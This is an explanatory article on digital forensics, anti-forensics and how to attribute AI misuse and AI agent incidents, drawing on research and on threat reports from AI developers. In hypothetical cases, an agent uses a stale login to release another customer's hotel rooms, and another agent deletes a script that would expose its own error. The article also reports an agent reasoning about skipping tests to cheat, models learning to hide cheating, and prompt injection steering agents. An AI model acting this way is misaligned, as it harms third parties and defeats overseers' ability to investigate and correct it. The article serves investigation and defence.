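# AI-Assisted Anti-Forensics and the Attribution of Misuse and Agent Incidents

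## Digital evidence, logs and AI agents

Digital forensics is the collection and study of data from computers, phones and networks to establish what happened in a past event, such as a crime, a break-in at a company, a leak or a malfunction. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022), a review by the US standards agency NIST, counted at least 11,000 laboratories doing this work in the United States and found that the field's methods rest on firm computer science. Anti-forensics consists of deliberate acts that leave an investigator with less evidence or less useful evidence. AI affects both. People can ask an AI model for help with almost any technical task, including hiding evidence. AI systems also now act on other people's computers with little human direction, so an investigator may trace an event to a piece of software and still have to find out who is responsible for it.

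### Traces and logs

A trace is any data that an action leaves behind, whether or not anyone meant to record it. *A Framework for Harmonizing Forensic Science Practices and Digital/Multimedia Evidence* (Pollitt, Casey and colleagues, 2018) defines a trace more widely, as "any modification, subsequently observable, resulting from an event". The idea goes back to a principle usually credited to Edmond Locard, that every contact leaves a trace. Under the wider definition, an absence can also be a trace, for example when a program numbers its records and number 4,012 is missing.

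Computers produce far more traces in ordinary use than the user sees. A phone may store the time and place of a photograph inside the picture file, and many systems keep spare copies of documents. Deleting a file often removes only the record of where its contents are stored, so an examiner can sometimes recover them until something else overwrites them. NIST warns that a recovered document may mix pieces of two originals, and that incriminating data on a second-hand drive may belong to the previous owner.

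A log is a planned record of events in a computer system, and each entry describes one event, such as a sign-in or a failed payment. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) lists operating systems, applications and security software among the usual sources. Much of what these sources record serves routine purposes such as tuning performance, while people keep an audit log so that someone else can later check what happened. In both cases a program writes each entry, and it records only what its designers and administrators set it to record. An investigator who finds logging switched off can switch it on, but this captures only later events and may alter the evidence or alert an intruder.

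### From data to evidence

NIST's 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* divides an investigation into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Other models divide it into more stages, but in much the same order.

Collection (or acquisition) starts with deciding what to fetch first. A computer's working memory is lost when the power goes off, and some logs overwrite their oldest entries, so investigators usually collect those before a disk, whose contents last longer. Some data belongs to others, and getting an internet provider's records, for example, typically takes a court order. The investigator then makes an exact copy and works on the copy. For an ordinary disk, a device called a write blocker sits between the disk and the examiner's computer and stops any command that would change the original. No such protection is usually available for phones,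 running machines or cloud data, which hold much of the evidence about AI systems and can change during copying.

During examination, analysts pick out the relevant records. In the NIST guide's example, a day's firewall log might hold millions of records, of which only five matter. During analysis, they connect the remaining records across logs, because no single log is enough. One log ties a suspicious event to a particular machine, that machine's own log ties it to a user account, and a third log lists what the account did next. The analyst then reports the findings. If two explanations fit the data, the analyst has to present both and try to rule out each one. Sometimes the analyst should report that no conclusion can be drawn yet.

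Throughout, the investigators maintain a chain of custody, which the *Chain Of Custody* entry in OSAC's forensic lexicon defines as a "chronological record of the transfer, handling and storage of an item". The record lists everyone who held the evidence, what they did to it and when. If someone alleges tampering, perhaps years later, the investigators can then respond without relying on memory.

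### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash provides a check that, unlike a chain of custody, doesn't depend on people filling in forms honestly. It is a short value that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size, and the same file always gives the same value. SHA-256, a widely used calculation, turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. "Hello" differs from "hello" by a single bit in the usual encoding, but its string begins 185f8db3, and the rest is just as different.

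The calculation is quick. Running it backwards, from the hash to the file, is not feasible, and neither is finding two different files with the same hash. So an investigator who hashes a disk copy on the day of the seizure, and gets the same value in court two years later, has good grounds for telling the judge that the copy has not changed. Guttman, White and Walraven (2022), in *Digital Evidence Preservation*, add some conditions:

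- The hash has to live somewhere that the people handling the evidence cannot reach. Otherwise whoever changes the file can replace the hash as well.
- It has to come early, since it offers no protection against changes that someone made before the calculation.
- Newer calculations are preferable, because with some older ones a forger can produce two versions of a file that share a hash.

A mismatch also needs interpretation. One corrupted bit on an ageing disk gives a completely different hash, just as a forgery would, and the mismatch alone does not separate the two. (Systems that protect whole logs link many hashes together in chains or trees.)

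A hash shows that data has stayed the same, and a digital signature also shows who signed it. The signer holds two matching long numbers called keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. Suppose a hotel issues a confirmation reading "two nights, 310 euros". The hotel's software hashes the message and combines the hash with the private key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. If a traveller changes 310 to 210, the check fails, and the traveller cannot make a new signature that passes. The hotel also cannot easily disown the original price, a property that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) calls non-repudiation.

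All of this depends on the private key staying secret, because a thief who copies it can sign as the hotel. A valid signature also doesn't show that the message is true, since the signature would be just as valid if a clerk had typed the wrong price.

### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, borrow a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

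The model by itself only takes in text and produces text. The software around it carries out actions such as opening a web page or saving a file. This software is usually called the harness, although Pirch and colleagues call it the runtime and others call it scaffolding. A tool is a program that the harness can run, such as a web search or an email sender.

Their running example is a user who asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness assembles a list of messages containing its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, anything useful in its memory (such as the user's town) and the request, and sends the list to the model. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text that specifies the weather tool, a place and dates. The harness runs the tool, adds the forecast to the end of the list and sends the whole list back. The model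 then returns a call to the spreadsheet tool. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

That growing list, once saved, is the transcript, the record of one agent run. It is the obvious first thing for an investigator to request. The user may have seen only part of it, since the settings determine how much of the intermediate traffic appears on screen. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, trusted instructions and text from untrusted outside sources went into the same list. A stranger can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. So the sentence in the transcript that triggered a harmful action may have been written by someone unknown to both the user and the operator.

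The harness usually writes the transcript, so its faults carry over into the record. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the harness passed on only some of the error messages. They therefore want separate logs for the model and for each part of the harness.

Many models also write out reasoning before they act, and a transcript may include it. During one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the written reasoning contained the plan to cheat by skipping the tests. But Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which such reasoning did not match the process that produced the answer, and a further finding that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Written reasoning is therefore useful but fallible evidence of why an agent did something.

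### One booking, four record-holders

A hypothetical case shows how evidence can be scattered across several companies. An engineering firm uses an agent to book staff travel. The harness runs on the firm's own server, a developer provides the model over the internet, and the agent views web pages through a browser that a third company hosts. An employee asks for two nights in Lyon during a trade fair, but everything is full. Forty minutes later the employee has a room. Without anyone at the firm asking it to, the agent has used the account of a contractor who left last year to sign in to the internal reservations system of a hotel wholesaler, one of the suppliers it had searched, and has released a block of twelve rooms that the wholesaler was holding for another customer.

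Four parties have records of their own. Assuming fairly ordinary logging, they would look like this.

| Record-holder | What it would have | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| The victim (the wholesaler) | The time of the sign-in, the contractor's account name, the network address of the hosted browser, the release of twelve rooms | Any sign that an agent did it, the firm's name, the request behind it |
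| An outside service (the browser company) | Which customer's session was running, when, and which sites it opened | The employee's request, the model's reasoning, whether the wholesaler had allowed the sign-in |
| The operator (the engineering firm) | The employee's request, the harness settings, the transcript if the harness saved one | How the developer trained or last changed the model, what happened inside the wholesaler's system |
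| The developer | The text that went into and came out of the model, the model version, the customer account | Whether the tool calls ran and what they did, who had a right to the login |

An investigator who starts with the wholesaler's log will first suspect the contractor, wrongly, because the contractor's name is in it. The network address leads to the browser company, which may well want a legal order before it identifies a customer. That company's records lead to the firm, and the investigator finds the employee's harmless request only there. Comparing records where they overlap is as important as following the links between them. If the wholesaler and the browser company both recorded the sign-in at 14:32 but the firm's transcript has nothing at that time, the transcript is incomplete and somebody has to explain the gap.

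All four sets of records may still leave some questions unanswered, such as where the agent got the contractor's login. If the login had been stored in the hosted browser since an earlier session, the transcript of this run might not contain the answer. Ezell and colleagues similarly point out that an agent's log may not show what a user agreed to in a previous browser session.

Logs may also be deleted before an investigator asks for them. In 2025, according to the same paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If the wholesaler notices its missing rooms in the sixth week, the developer's copy may already have been routinely deleted. An investigator has to consider that possibility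 before treating a gap in the logs as anti-forensics.

### Why attribution matters

Attribution is a reasoned judgement, with a stated confidence, about who or what caused an event and who is responsible for it. These are separate questions, and NIST illustrates this with the example of a stolen horse. Whether a boot print by the stall came from a ranch hand's boot is a question of source, and whether he led the horse away is a question of activity. The court decides whether he stole it. His phone contains a picture of a similar horse at his brother's farm and messages to a livestock market, which help considerably in deciding whether he led the horse away but do not settle whether he stole it. In the Lyon case, the corresponding questions are whether the session came from the firm's agent, whether the agent released the rooms, and who is responsible for the release.

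How far an investigator must trace an incident depends on the purpose. To stop the harm, the wholesaler can close the contractor's account without knowing who used it. Repair requires more information, since someone has to establish which rooms were affected, what the other customer lost and how many hours the staff spent fixing the problem. Liability is harder to settle. The firm ran the agent, the developer built the model, and the wholesaler left a departed contractor's account open, so a court might find fault with each of them. Deterrence requires liability to be likely enough that operators and developers take care beforehand, and people who mean harm must expect an investigator to trace it to them.

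Learning from an incident requires knowing what caused it as well as who was responsible. Ezell and colleagues look for causes in the system (its training, standing instructions and harness), in the context (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered) and in errors during the run itself. The remedy differs for each. Clearer instructions may be enough if the Lyon agent misread its task, but probably not if it got the idea from a web page. Even good access does not guarantee an answer. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, the company had access to its own system and documentation but could only hypothesize that several changes that looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem in combination.

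## What counts as anti-forensics

Calling a missing log anti-forensic accuses somebody of wanting it gone. Researchers have never agreed on when that accusation is fair. In the review *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026) compare eight definitions of anti-forensics and find that people still use the term vaguely and inconsistently. Three of the eight illustrate most of the disagreement.

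### Three definitions

Rogers's 2006 slides, *Anti-Forensics*, define anti-forensics as any effort to harm the "existence, amount and/or quality of evidence from a crime scene", or to make evidence hard or impossible to examine. This covers nearly everything a suspect might do to a disk, but the words "crime scene" make it too narrow. Many investigations start without a crime, or before anyone knows whether there was one. Read literally, the definition excludes an employee who wipes a laptop before an internal inquiry into a lost contract.

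Harris (2006) wanted a definition that the whole field could share, and defined anti-forensics as attempts to compromise "the availability or usefulness of evidence to the forensics process". This wording drops the reference to a crime scene. It also separates availability from usefulness, since a deleted email is unavailable, while an email with a forged date is available but misleading. *Android Anti-forensics* (2014) quotes a longer version of the definition, in which compromising availability includes preventing evidence from existing.

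Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger (2016), in *Anti-forensics*, found a common core in fourteen earlier definitions: any attempt to interfere with "scientifically valid forensic investigations", whether by altering, disrupting or negating them. Taken literally, "scientifically valid" would exclude sabotage of a careless investigation. A more important problem is that an attempt seems to require intention, yet they say their definition includes tools that nobody meant to be anti-forensic, such as encryption and virtual private networks (which route a user's traffic through another computer).

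Because of this breadth, the 308 anti-forensic tools that Conlan and colleagues collected include 127 for encryption and 33 peer-to-peer networking programs, which let users exchange files directly. Without those two groups, 148 tools remain, fewer than half. Treating all 308 as software made to thwart investigators would therefore be badly misleading.

Harris's wording seems the most workable if "deliberate" is added, because "attempts" only hints at a purpose and people read it differently. *Anti-Forensic Threat Modeling* (Hoelz and Maues, 2017) starts from almost the same wording, then says that legitimate passwords and encryption can achieve the anti-forensic result. They can, but the hard cases below depend on whether that result is enough for the label.

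### Six ways to damage evidence

Harris and Rogers each sorted anti-forensic acts into four classes, but not the same four. Put together, their schemes give six.

| Effect on the evidence | Class in Harris | Class in Rogers |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys it | Destruction | Artifact wiping |
| Hides it | Hiding | Data hiding |
| Prevents it from existing | Source elimination | None |
| Falsifies it | Counterfeiting | None; false information comes under trail obfuscation |
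| Obscures the trail to a person | None | Trail obfuscation |
| Attacks the forensic process | None | Attacks against tools and processes |

The categories of anti-forensics overlap. Rogers puts log-cleaning programs under trail obfuscation, though they destroy evidence, and Hoelz and Maues list changes to a file's attributes under both destruction and counterfeiting. It is more useful for investigators to classify an act by the mistake it may lead them to make.

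Destroying evidence makes it risky to draw conclusions from its absence. Thompson and Scurich (2018), in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, define negative forensic evidence as the failure to find a trace after looking for it. They warn against dismissing it with the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Negative evidence can be valuable. Suppose a server records 99 of every 100 sign-ins, and the log has no entry for a certain contractor on Tuesday. The entry is certain to be missing if the contractor stayed away, but has only a 1% chance of being missing if the contractor signed in. A missing entry is therefore 100 times as likely if the contractor stayed away. Now suppose there is an even chance that a contractor who signed in would have deleted the entry afterwards. The chance of a missing entry after a sign-in rises to 50.5%, so a missing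 entry is only about twice as likely if the contractor stayed away.

Deletion often leaves traces, though. Conlan and colleagues recount a 2005 test of six anti-forensic tools by a researcher named Geiger. Every tool had flaws that could let an examiner recover data, and each left a recognisable signature. *When finding nothing may be evidence of something* calls such traces "digital tool marks", after the marks that a crowbar leaves on a door frame. A tool mark is evidence that somebody ran a deletion program, but it reveals much less about what the program removed. People also run such programs before selling a computer. Copies held by others also survive, unless the person deleting the data can reach them.

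Hidden evidence still exists, so the likely mistake is to believe that a search was complete. The presence of a hiding tool is a clue, as Hoelz and Maues note, and so is encrypted data, which an examiner can often see but not read. Schneider and colleagues think "masking" would be a better word than "hiding" for encryption. One method they reviewed conceals an entire section of a disk, but mainly from automated tools, and closer analysis can find it.

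Evidence that was never created can't be recovered. If someone has switched off logging, the system's own records look the same whether nothing happened afterward or a great deal did. Signs of the switching off usually survive, such as a changed setting or a busy log that ends abruptly, as do any records kept by outside parties.

Falsification is potentially worse than any of these, because it leads the investigator towards a wrong answer instead of leaving the question open. It is also hard to do well, because one event leaves many related traces, and a forger who changes one has to adjust the others to match. In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering* (Freiling and Hösch, 2018), some participants forged digital evidence and others tried to tell the forgeries from originals. Nobody took a forgery for an original. Detecting a forgery consistently took less effort than making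 it, even when the forger had full control over the evidence, and an internally consistent forgery took more effort as that control decreased. *Tampering with Digital Evidence is Hard* (Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, 2020) reports similar experiments on copies of computer memory, with graduate students and forensic professionals. Adding signs of a false network connection proved harder still.

One weakness of the experiments is that participants knew they might be looking at a forgery, whereas an examiner with a heavy caseload may have no reason to suspect one. Real cases can't show how often forgeries succeed. One of the researchers explains in the Forensic Focus talk *Prudent Design Principles for Digital Tampering Experiments* that nobody would notice a good forgery in the real world, so controlled experiments are currently the best way to study them. The finding about control probably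 applies to real cases better than the detection rate does. In the Lyon case, the engineering firm could rewrite its own transcript but could not change the wholesaler's log or the browser company's, and a false story would have to fit both.

An inconsistency does not prove falsification either. Many systems count time from 1 January 1970, so a file with that date may come from a program that never filled the date in, rather than from someone who forged it.

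Obscuring the trail breaks the link between an event and whoever caused it but leaves the event itself visible. Investigators usually go wrong by stopping at an intermediary, such as the owner of a hijacked account. On most cryptocurrency systems, for example, anyone can see the payments but not the names of the people behind them. Schneider and colleagues describe commercial services that go further by mixing many customers' transactions so that investigators can't follow the money. The victim's records of the event usually survive, and investigators may also be able to get the intermediaries' records if a court can compel their release.

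The last class targets the investigation's tools, procedures or people. Such an attack can slow an examination, produce false results or compromise the examiner's computer. Rogers warned that more automated tools are more susceptible, although he thought that attacks on the copying of evidence mostly make it obvious that something is wrong. Conlan and colleagues added attacks on investigators' integrity, such as smear campaigns. Once someone finds a serious flaw in a widely used tool, a defence lawyer can question every result it has produced, even if no one ever exploited the flaw. If the original data survives, a second examiner can check a disputed result by running a different tool on that data.

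Delaying an investigation can do as much harm as deleting evidence, because other companies may routinely discard their logs while the investigator is still looking for a hidden file.

### Two decades of research

Many relevant papers don't contain the word "anti-forensics", so Schneider and colleagues searched the full text of three scientific databases for terms such as "anti" and "counter" together with keywords from Conlan's taxonomy. The search closed in July 2024 and returned 12,853 papers. They dropped duplicates, papers in other languages, papers from before 2000 and uncited papers from before 2023. Screening titles and abstracts left 1,680. They kept the 123 whose main subject was explicitly anti-forensics.

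Of the 123 papers, 57 deal only with countermeasures, 36 only with anti-forensic techniques and 30 with both. The authors take this as reassurance that the field is not mass-producing methods for criminals. They also see a drawback, because digital forensics lacks computer security's established practice of attacking systems to strengthen them. They say it is still unclear whether the countermeasures cover the known techniques. Most countermeasures are reactive, looking for signs of tampering after the fact, and fewer protect the record beforehand.

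Falsification or manipulation is the most studied class, with 42 papers, ahead of hiding (29), attacks on forensic tools or methods (25), wiping (19) and trail obfuscation (14). Encryption and steganography, which conceals a message inside something innocent such as a picture, have 8 papers each. These counts overlap because 34 papers cover more than one type. In Conlan's collection of 308 tools, by contrast, 153 hide data, 113 wipe it and only two fabricate it. Researchers may find forgery more interesting than ordinary users do, or people may forge evidence without special software. Neither count measures what offenders do, and *When finding nothing may be evidence of something* notes the field's lack of empirical evidence on how many people use such tools.

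Schneider and colleagues included only papers with a legal or investigative context, which excluded most research on deepfakes and much of the work on malicious software. They acknowledge that this left out many potentially interesting papers.

About half of the research concerns data on disks and other storage. Three papers cover cloud systems, and one covers graphics processors, on which AI models commonly run. The review found no anti-forensic research on the investigation of AI systems or on investigators' use of AI. Most of the evidence in the Lyon case would be in these little-studied areas, on a hosted browser service and a model developer's servers. Some work has appeared since the review's search ended, including *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), which covers evidence that misleads an AI examiner.

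Only four of the 123 papers discuss ethics explicitly. That is very few for a subject in which publishing a weakness can help people exploit it, and it may be connected with how seldom researchers release their software. They developed software for 45 of the papers and made it public for 15.

### Privacy, evasion and poor records

People protecting their privacy may use the same methods as people destroying evidence. *Anti-Forensics and Digital Privacy*, a Coastal Carolina University course page, presents anti-forensic techniques as a defence against companies that identify people across their devices and stockpile data about them. A student in that course who hides information from advertisers and data thieves would unintentionally make a detective's job harder if the detective later needed it. Seven papers in the Schneider review likewise present their methods as protection against surveillance.

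Evasion of detection differs from anti-forensics mainly in timing. An intruder who stays below an alarm's threshold is trying to avoid notice during the intrusion, while anti-forensics targets whoever later tries to reconstruct it. One act can do both, since switching off a monitoring program silences the alarm and also leaves a gap in the record. An early definition, from 2002, even equated anti-forensics with hiding an attempted intrusion. But the two occur separately often enough to keep separate names. Malware researchers mostly use "anti-forensic" for programs that evade antivirus scanners, and Schneider and colleagues suggest that "anti-incident response" would describe this better.

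Evidence can also be missing because of poor record-keeping, with no adversary involved. A company may never have switched its logs on, or may have kept them for only a week to save money. Schneider and colleagues count a hacker running a tool to delete log files as anti-forensics, but a cloud provider deleting old data for economic reasons as a challenge for investigators. For effects without a proven motive, they suggest other researchers' term "counter-forensic effects", which lets an investigator report that evidence is missing without accusing anyone.

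### Does anti-forensics require intent?

The disagreement is sharpest over an iPhone that the FBI recovered after the San Bernardino attack of December 2015, in which two attackers killed 14 people. The county government had issued the phone to one of the attackers, who was an employee. The phone encrypted its contents and could erase them after repeated wrong passwords. Conlan and colleagues call these features built-in anti-forensic techniques. Schneider and colleagues hold that a smartphone's default encryption is not anti-forensic, even when the phone is part of an investigation.

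The broad view is reasonable for cataloguing what investigators find, but it fails when someone has to draw a conclusion about a person. An investigator sees the effect first and may never learn the motive, so a catalogue that left out ordinary encryption would be a poor guide to what is on people's devices. For this reason, Conlan and colleagues include a category called "possible indications" for software and circumstances that might point to anti-forensic activity but might be innocent. However, encryption is now standard on phones, so counting it as anti-forensic would apply the label to almost every phone owner, and the label would no longer help distinguish suspects from bystanders.

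According to Schneider and colleagues, legal scholars distinguish a narrow sense of anti-forensics, which covers deliberate measures to obstruct law enforcement, from a broad sense, which covers any technology that complicates an investigation. The narrow sense is better for attribution, although it should also cover obstruction of investigators who are not police. It requires investigators to establish intent from evidence. The timing and selectivity of a deletion can help, since a routine clear-out removes everything of a certain age, while a person with something to hide may remove three messages out of four thousand. It also matters whether the act broke with the person's habits and what they knew at the time.

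Whether a journalist commits an anti-forensic act by encrypting a laptop that contains the names of confidential sources depends on intent. If the laptop came encrypted and the journalist never thought about it, there was no anti-forensic act. If the journalist encrypted it because of thieves, the act was deliberate but not aimed at obstructing an investigator. Often, however, the journalist is worried about the police, and then that aim is present. It seems better to accept that this is anti-forensics, and that it may be lawful and even admirable, than to narrow the definition to cover only bad people. Schneider and colleagues list journalists and activists among the people for whom some researchers develop anti-forensic methods. Whether the journalist did anything wrong is a separate question that depends on the law and on who is looking for the names.

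Whether scheduled log deletion counts as anti-forensics depends on intent. If a firm set its server three years ago to discard logs after 30 days, and the entries about an incident disappear on day 31, nobody was trying to obstruct the investigation. The case changes if the firm shortens the period to seven days in the week after a complaint arrives. A harder case is a manager who learns of the incident on day 10, realises what the schedule will do, and lets it run. The manager has not deleted anything, and most definitions refer to attempts or activities. But knowingly letting the deletion run in order to lose the evidence has the same purpose and result as deleting the file by hand, so it belongs with anti-forensics. If the manager simply forgot, it is poor record-keeping, though the firm may still have broken a duty to preserve the logs. An investigator would therefore want the history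 of the retention setting and the date the manager first heard of the incident.

The provider and the customer of a disposable computing environment can have different intentions. Some hosted services give each customer a fresh virtual computer, which exists only as software, and reset it when the session ends. The provider has good reason to do this, since the next customer should not inherit the last one's files or infections, but the reset also removes traces that an ordinary computer would have kept. In a related example, Conlan and colleagues describe an encrypted virtual machine, which its owner can later delete as a single file, as a possible indication of anti-forensics. A provider that offers resets is not practising anti-forensics, and neither is a customer who wants a clean machine for testing. A customer who chooses the service because the traces will vanish is practising anti-forensics,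 even though the technology and the missing data are the same. The environment alone can't show why a customer chose the service, but messages from before the session might, and the provider's billing and network records may survive the reset.

An agent that cleans up after its task is the hardest of the four cases to classify. An agent moving a company's customer database to a new server might overwrite some records by mistake, then delete its working folder, which held the only copy of the script that overwrote them. If the agent was following the operator's standing instructions to leave the server clean, nobody intended to obstruct an investigation, so the deletion had a counter-forensic effect but was not an anti-forensic act. If an employee told the agent to remove the script before the auditors came, the employee used the agent to commit an anti-forensic act.

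The remaining case is an agent that deletes the folder without being told to. It is debatable whether a language model can intend something in the sense the definitions require, but an investigator can make some progress without settling that by checking whether the deletion depends on the prospect of an investigation. The operator could run the same agent on copies of the task many times, with and without a mistake in the work, and with and without a notice that someone will review the files. If the agent deletes the folder every time, it does so out of habit, but if it does so mainly when the files would expose a mistake, it is behaving as a person hiding something would, and the word "deliberate" begins to fit.

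Such a test has limits, because the model may have changed since the incident and a pattern across a hundred reruns does not establish why one deletion happened. Judging what a real agent intended requires evidence from that incident. The company in this example needs the script whatever the reason for the deletion, and it may still find the text in the transcript if the harness recorded what the agent wrote.

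## What AI assistance adds to anti-forensics

Someone who wants to hide what they did on a computer can ask an AI model for help, or hand the whole job to an agent. (An agent can also destroy evidence with no malicious user behind it, which raises different questions.) The argument that AI will make investigations harder has four steps:

1. Concealing evidence used to take skill, time and attention.
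2. Few people had enough of all three, so they made mistakes that gave them away.
3. AI supplies the skill, time and attention cheaply.
4. More people will therefore leave fewer traces, or more misleading ones.

A documented case can show that somebody used AI for anti-forensics, while a test shows only that a model could do it, and any further claim is inference. Most of the cases below come from Anthropic and OpenAI reports on accounts they have banned. The companies can read what a user asked for but often can't see what the user did with the answer. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that it could not verify what a group of Russian-speaking malware developers did outside ChatGPT. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic writes that it loses sight of influence operations once they go live and then depends on outside research. The reports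 are therefore good evidence that users asked for help with concealment, but much weaker evidence of what investigators later failed to find.

### Did concealment need skill?

Plain deletion has long required little skill. Conlan and colleagues' 2016 collection already included many wiping programs. Splunk's *Autonomous Adversaries* cites a dataset of attackers' behaviour from 2020 to 2024 in which clearing event logs ranked 15th among techniques, with a frequency of 15.4%.

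The hard part is knowing what else to delete. Okoye, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Forensics Evolution, Platform Coverage, and Mobile Residual Evidence*, reviewed 197 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Eighteen of them reported what was left on phones after anti-forensic activity, with 93 observations of surviving evidence in total. Okoye and colleagues conclude that anti-forensics on phones tends to displace evidence rather than erase it. Money and planning don't necessarily solve the problem. Ghost, an encrypted messaging platform that organised criminals used until police dismantled it in 2024, had self-destructing messages, remote wiping and specially modified phones, but investigators still recovered critical evidence from the phones they seized.

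Freiling and Hösch's experiments showed that forgery is also hard. The first step of the argument therefore holds well for forgery and thorough deletion, but poorly for wiping a disk or a single log.

### The mistakes that gave people away

The threat reports describe plenty of mistakes by malicious actors, many of them made while using AI. Members of three Iranian propaganda institutions used virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, Anthropic's model, which is not available in Iran, but repeatedly named their institutions, locations and jobs in their conversations with it. A French-speaking data thief, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group, ran a large credential-stealing operation but left several access tokens and the address of one of its servers exposed. OpenAI describes a group that used ChatGPT to adjust the tone and regional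 vocabulary of its phishing emails but left implausible contact details in the signatures.

These cases can't show how often mistakes give people away, because the reports include only people the companies caught. Anyone who successfully used AI to hide would be missing from them.

AI seems to have removed language as one source of mistakes. According to Anthropic, an actor who knew no Arabic and was aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to try to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria. Claude wrote messages in the regional dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and checked the drafts while playing an Arabic-speaking expert. In another case, people linked to an Iranian opposition movement had an agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts from a clone of his account.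 Investigators who rely on odd phrasing to spot a foreigner, or on familiar phrasing to recognise an individual, have less evidence in such cases.

### What people ask AI to hide

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the best figures on how often concealment comes up. The study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classifies their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The most common category was defense evasion, which 84.4% of the actors used.

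Of the 832 actors, 84.4% sought help with defense evasion, but this was mainly to avoid notice during a break-in rather than for anti-forensics. 64.7% disguised files or code so that security software would not recognise them, 54.8% tried to get past or interfere with that software, and 30.3% worked on running malicious code inside legitimate programs. Interfering with security software can also leave a gap in the record. The catalogue counts clearing logs as defense evasion too, but it is not among the three leading techniques, so presumably fewer than 30.3% of the actors asked for it.

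Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 do not represent all banned accounts, let alone all attackers. They had no comparison group of attackers who worked without AI. The 84.4% figure therefore shows that concealment is a routine request among these users, but not that AI has made concealment more common. Evasion was about equally frequent among the actors with the highest and lowest risk scores, which also fits the idea that it is a routine request.

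The evidence on other kinds of concealment consists of individual cases, with no rates. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so counting them would reveal little about typical misuse.

Destroying evidence is the rarest form of anti-forensics in these accounts and the hardest to interpret. One Iranian actor used Claude to develop surveillance software with self-deleting parts and a component that destroyed browsing data. Anthropic also found an instruction for wiping a drive. The self-deletion looks like concealment, but the wiping could equally have been meant to hide evidence or to harm the victim, and Anthropic does not say which. The actor used Claude to build and test the software, not to run live operations.

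The evidence of falsification is clearer. A Russian-speaking actor in the Central African Republic forged communications from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry, based on original design files. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that Russian operatives in Latin America used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. They also set up a research centre through an invented identity, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for and did most of the research themselves. An investigator who questioned those employees would get honest answers that pointed away from Russia.

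Influence operations, almost by definition, also try to hide their traces. Anthropic reports a trend toward increased operational security among them. People removed codenames and metadata (the descriptive data stored with a file) before delivering their work, and asked Claude to make text look less machine-written. OpenAI found a scam network that had removed long dashes from its messages, either by asking the model or by hand, apparently because people online treat them as a sign of AI. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that Russian users hid behind virtual private networks while promoting a think tank tied to an influence operation. Virtual private networks don't require AI, and AI helped with only part of the concealment by AI users in these reports.

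AI assistance can also obscure trails that aren't digital. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude draft purchasing emails that disguised the goods' end user and plan a chain of importers to obscure their destination. A customs investigator would find paperwork that was complete but misleading.

Outside sources confirm some of these operations, but they seldom cover the concealment. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the Central African case. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat researchers published their own account of an attack on hotel Wi-Fi guests that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. Anthropic says the same group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild the malware until they did not. Anthropic is the only source here for the rebuilding, which would also hinder investigators,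 because one way they link two break-ins is by finding the same malware in both.

### Cheaper, but is it new?

In October 2025, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of its models giving attackers novel capabilities. One Chinese-language group's requests for help with concealment were only for "touch-ups", such as renaming parts of a program. A year later, Anthropic argued that AI had closed the gap in labour and tools between state services and individuals, and that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was behind it.

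The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. Models improved a great deal in the interval, and Anthropic also says that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique. It claims that work that used to need a team now needs one person and a set of agents. That reduction in labor is enough to support the uplift argument, which doesn't depend on AI inventing new ways to hide things. A familiar method becomes a bigger problem for investigators if many more people can use it carefully.

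Published tests provide little evidence of what AI assistance adds to anti-forensics. Splunk reports scores for three models from 2024 on clearing event logs on three operating systems. The nine scores range from 0% to 80% and average about 27%, and a model that did well on one system could fail completely on another. These results are now out of date. By mid-2026, Guru and colleagues described Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so current models can very probably clear an event log. The scores also don't measure whether an examiner could still have reconstructed the events from other records, which is what an investigator would most want to know.

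Most academic research on AI-driven anti-forensics concerns media files. Okoye and colleagues created a category for AI-driven anti-forensics and applied it only to methods for which AI was essential. It covers generating false content, fooling the software that detects manipulation, and training a system to remove the traces that manipulation leaves. Every example they found involved images, audio or video, and none involved phones. Schneider and colleagues likewise describe research on making a photograph appear to come from a different camera.

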